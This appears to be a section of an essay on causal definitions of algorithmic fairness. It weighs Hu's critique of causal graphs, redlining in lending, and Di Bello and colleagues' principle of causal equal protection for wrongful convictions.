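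In the statistics blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, Jessica concludes from Hu's example that experts would have to agree on which paths are fair and which populations to use for the estimates. Complete agreement may not be necessary, because an auditor can calculate the result for every reasonably defensible counterpart. An employer with a cut-off of 3.75 rejects Jamal but would call back every counterpart with an adjusted grade, so the auditor needs to know only that the unfair effect is larger than 0.05. With a cut-off of 3.85, the auditor should report that the answer depends on the counterpart. *Causal Humility* stresses that a causal account of unfairness can explain more than a statistical comparison, but is only as reliable as the causal model behind it.

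### What the labels add

Hu's other objection is that the graph cannot be the basis of a moral judgement about the outcome, because that judgement determines the graph. Suppose an analyst labels some paths unfair, removes their effects and looks at the resulting decisions. The analyst will accept the labels if the decisions seem fair and change them if the decisions seem unfair.

One of her examples is Stuyvesant High School, an elite public school in New York that had recently admitted fewer than ten Black students. People can decide whether this is acceptable by asking what elite public schools are for and whether they should be racially balanced. Another example is the gap in health between Black and white Americans. She thinks it doesn't matter how healthy Black people would have been in an elaborate alternative world, since the existing inequality can be unjust anyway. She advises designers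 of fair procedures to start from the outcomes that a racially just procedure would produce.

A defender of causal graphs can reply that drawing one makes the moral judgement explicit and commits the analyst to consequences in other cases. Hu partly accepts the first point, saying that drawing a diagram might be productive for public debate. For example, two people who argue about whether a lender is "racist" may discover from the loan graph that they agree about postcode and disagree only about income.

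An analyst might accept the path through choice of department at Berkeley because applicants chose where to apply. People also choose where to live, within limits, so the same reason seems to justify the path through postcode. If the analyst replies that segregation and prices restricted where Black families could live, she has to ask whether upbringing and discouragement also restricted women's choices. She may find a relevant difference between the two cases, or she may have to change one of her verdicts.

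But this pressure comes from her reason for the label, not from the label itself. The formal definitions let an analyst mark department as resolving and postcode as a proxy without explaining either choice. Someone who never drew a graph could also be held to the principle that free choices justify unequal results. The graph helps mainly because the analyst must say which arrow the principle applies to.

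Hu's argument also overlooks that once the labels are fixed, the analyst can't choose the size of the effect. Someone might label postcode a redlining variable, expect it to explain most of a lender's racial gap, and find that it explains almost none. The analyst could then relabel income to get the expected answer, as Hu would say, but that would mean accusing every lender who uses income of discrimination, which most people would be reluctant to do. An auditor can make such adjustments harder to hide by publishing the labels and the reasons for them before calculating anything.

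Starting from outcomes can hide differences in how lenders make decisions. Two banks could each have an approval rate 20 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants, one because it refuses loans in listed districts and the other because it lends only to people who earn enough to repay. Their outcomes would be identical, but only the first bank would be redlining, and an order to stop using postcodes would not change the second bank's decisions. Hu's objection is therefore persuasive when the question is what a school system or a society should achieve, but much less so when a court has to decide whether a particular lender did something wrong.

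### Equal risks for the innocent

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, propose that fairness depends on whether race exposes people to a higher risk of a mistaken decision, not on removing the influence of race. They develop the idea for criminal trials, where the worst mistake is convicting an innocent person.

Comparing how often courts convict innocent members of each group is not enough to show unfair treatment. Di Bello and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Two rooms hold 20 people each, and a perfectly calibrated score gives each person's chance of being guilty. In the first room, ten people have a score of 0.9 and ten have 0.1. In the second, ten have 0.6 and ten have 0.4. Each room contains ten innocent people on average. If a court convicts everyone who scores above 0.5, it convicts on average one innocent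 person in the first room and four in the second. Yet the court treats nobody unfairly because of their room, since moving to the other room would not change anyone's score.

Looking for influence from race is not enough either. Suppose that discrimination lowers Black people's incomes and that poverty leads some people to commit burglary. A burglar leaves footprints, and the court convicts him because they match his shoes:

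Race → Income → Burglary → Footprints → Conviction

Suppose a burglar is convicted on the evidence of his footprints, and the causal path from his race to his conviction begins with an injustice. He can still hardly complain that the court treated him unfairly, because he left the footprints by committing the burglary. Di Bello and colleagues call such evidence *diagnostic*, meaning that the crime caused it. *Predictive* evidence, such as a violent childhood, is a cause of crime, and an innocent person can have had a violent childhood too.

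Their principle, *causal equal protection*, compares the risks of innocent people. Let D = 1 stand for a conviction and G = 0 for innocence. For any two groups a and a′, the following must hold:

P(D = 1 | do(A = a), do(G = 0)) = P(D = 1 | do(A = a′), do(G = 0))

Setting G to 0 makes the defendant innocent regardless of how race affects crime, so the path through burglary and footprints no longer affects conviction. All the other paths from race to conviction still count, but only their combined effect has to be zero.

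Di Bello and colleagues combine the paths because of a case that involves redlining. Segregation has left many Black people living close to high-crime areas, so witnesses are more likely to see them near a crime scene even when they are innocent. Suppose that witnesses place 10 percent of innocent Black defendants and 5 percent of innocent white defendants near the scene. If the court convicts 40 percent of the innocent people placed there, and no other innocent people, the risk of a wrongful conviction is 4 percent for innocent Black defendants and 2 percent for innocent white defendants. It would be odd to ban eyewitnesses for this reason. Di Bello and colleagues would instead have the court give such testimony less weight against Black defendants. If the court convicted only 20 percent of the innocent Black defendants placed at the scene, both risks would be 2 percent, because the direct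 use of race would cancel its indirect influence, as in the linear hiring model.

A court could do better by considering where defendants live. Suppose that 60 percent of the Black defendants and 20 percent of the white defendants live near the scene, and that witnesses place 15 percent of innocent local people there but only 2.5 percent of other innocent people. Witnesses would then place the same 10 percent of innocent Black defendants and 5 percent of innocent white defendants at the scene. If the court discounted the testimony against all local defendants and convicted about 7 percent of the innocent ones placed at the scene, every innocent defendant would face a risk of about 1 percent. This would also protect innocent white defendants who live nearby, whose risk would remain 6 percent under the adjustment by race. Guilty local people would be harder to convict, but local people often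 have an innocent reason to be in the area.

Causal equal protection replaces the labels on indirect paths with a single test, which is whether the path runs through the facts that the decision is about. An unjust origin is neither necessary nor sufficient for a path to count as unfair. Di Bello and colleagues imagine people of one race who earn less because their culture values a modest life. Nothing about that path is unjust, but Di Bello and colleagues think a court would still treat these people unfairly if it took low income as evidence of guilt.

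They leave open whether the principle applies outside trials, and it seems too strict for lending. The equivalent rule would require that people who would repay face the same risk of refusal whatever their race. In the earlier lending example, half of the racial gap of 0.20 passes through postcode and half through income. Both variables come before repayment, so neither path runs through it, and the whole gap would count against the lender. A burglary leaves evidence, but lenders must decide before any default happens, so they have only predictive evidence. Almost any useful criterion would break the rule wherever race has affected people's finances, unless the lender also adjusted its decisions by race.

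Adding the paths together can also hide redlining. If a bank penalised one mostly Black district and favoured another by the same amount, Black applicants as a group could face the same risk of refusal as white applicants, but some applicants from the penalised district would still be refused because of their address. Labelling individual variables would reveal this.

Di Bello and colleagues briefly consider the objection that race isn't a separate cause. They suggest representing race by the strength of an arrow instead of by a variable, for instance by how strongly a violent childhood leads to crime. As sketched, this doesn't work, because setting a defendant's guilt to zero cuts every arrow into guilt, and the strength of the arrow from a violent childhood can then no longer affect the risk of conviction. The revised principle would therefore allow a violent childhood as evidence, which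 the original was meant to exclude. To avoid this, race would have to affect something else, such as how common violent childhoods are in each group.

In a later paper, *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) avoid this difficulty by hypothetically removing the injustice instead of changing the person's race. They compare two ways of deciding where to send the police. One forecasts crime from past records, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to detect crimes as they happen. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, so Hellman's principle against compounding injustice seems to count equally against both. Loi and colleagues ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would be, but they argue that past crime records mostly would not, because segregation and lack of investment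 concentrate crime in certain neighbourhoods. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station would pass the test, since crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

The test gives plausible results in the main cases here. A reading test would still identify good proofreaders if all schools had been equal. A postcode that predicts falling house prices only because lenders have avoided the district would no longer predict them in a world without redlining. Car theft is harder to judge, because some of it would cluster around stations and nightlife anyway, and an insurer's records don't show how much. To work that out, an analyst has to imagine a society without segregation, a much larger change than giving Jamal a white counterpart.

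Loi and colleagues treat failing the test as a reason to be more cautious about using evidence to punish or restrict people, not as a ban on using it. The same crime records might be acceptable for deciding where to improve street lighting. A refused loan or a higher insurance premium is neither a punishment nor a form of help, so it is unclear how cautious a lender or an insurer would have to be under the test.
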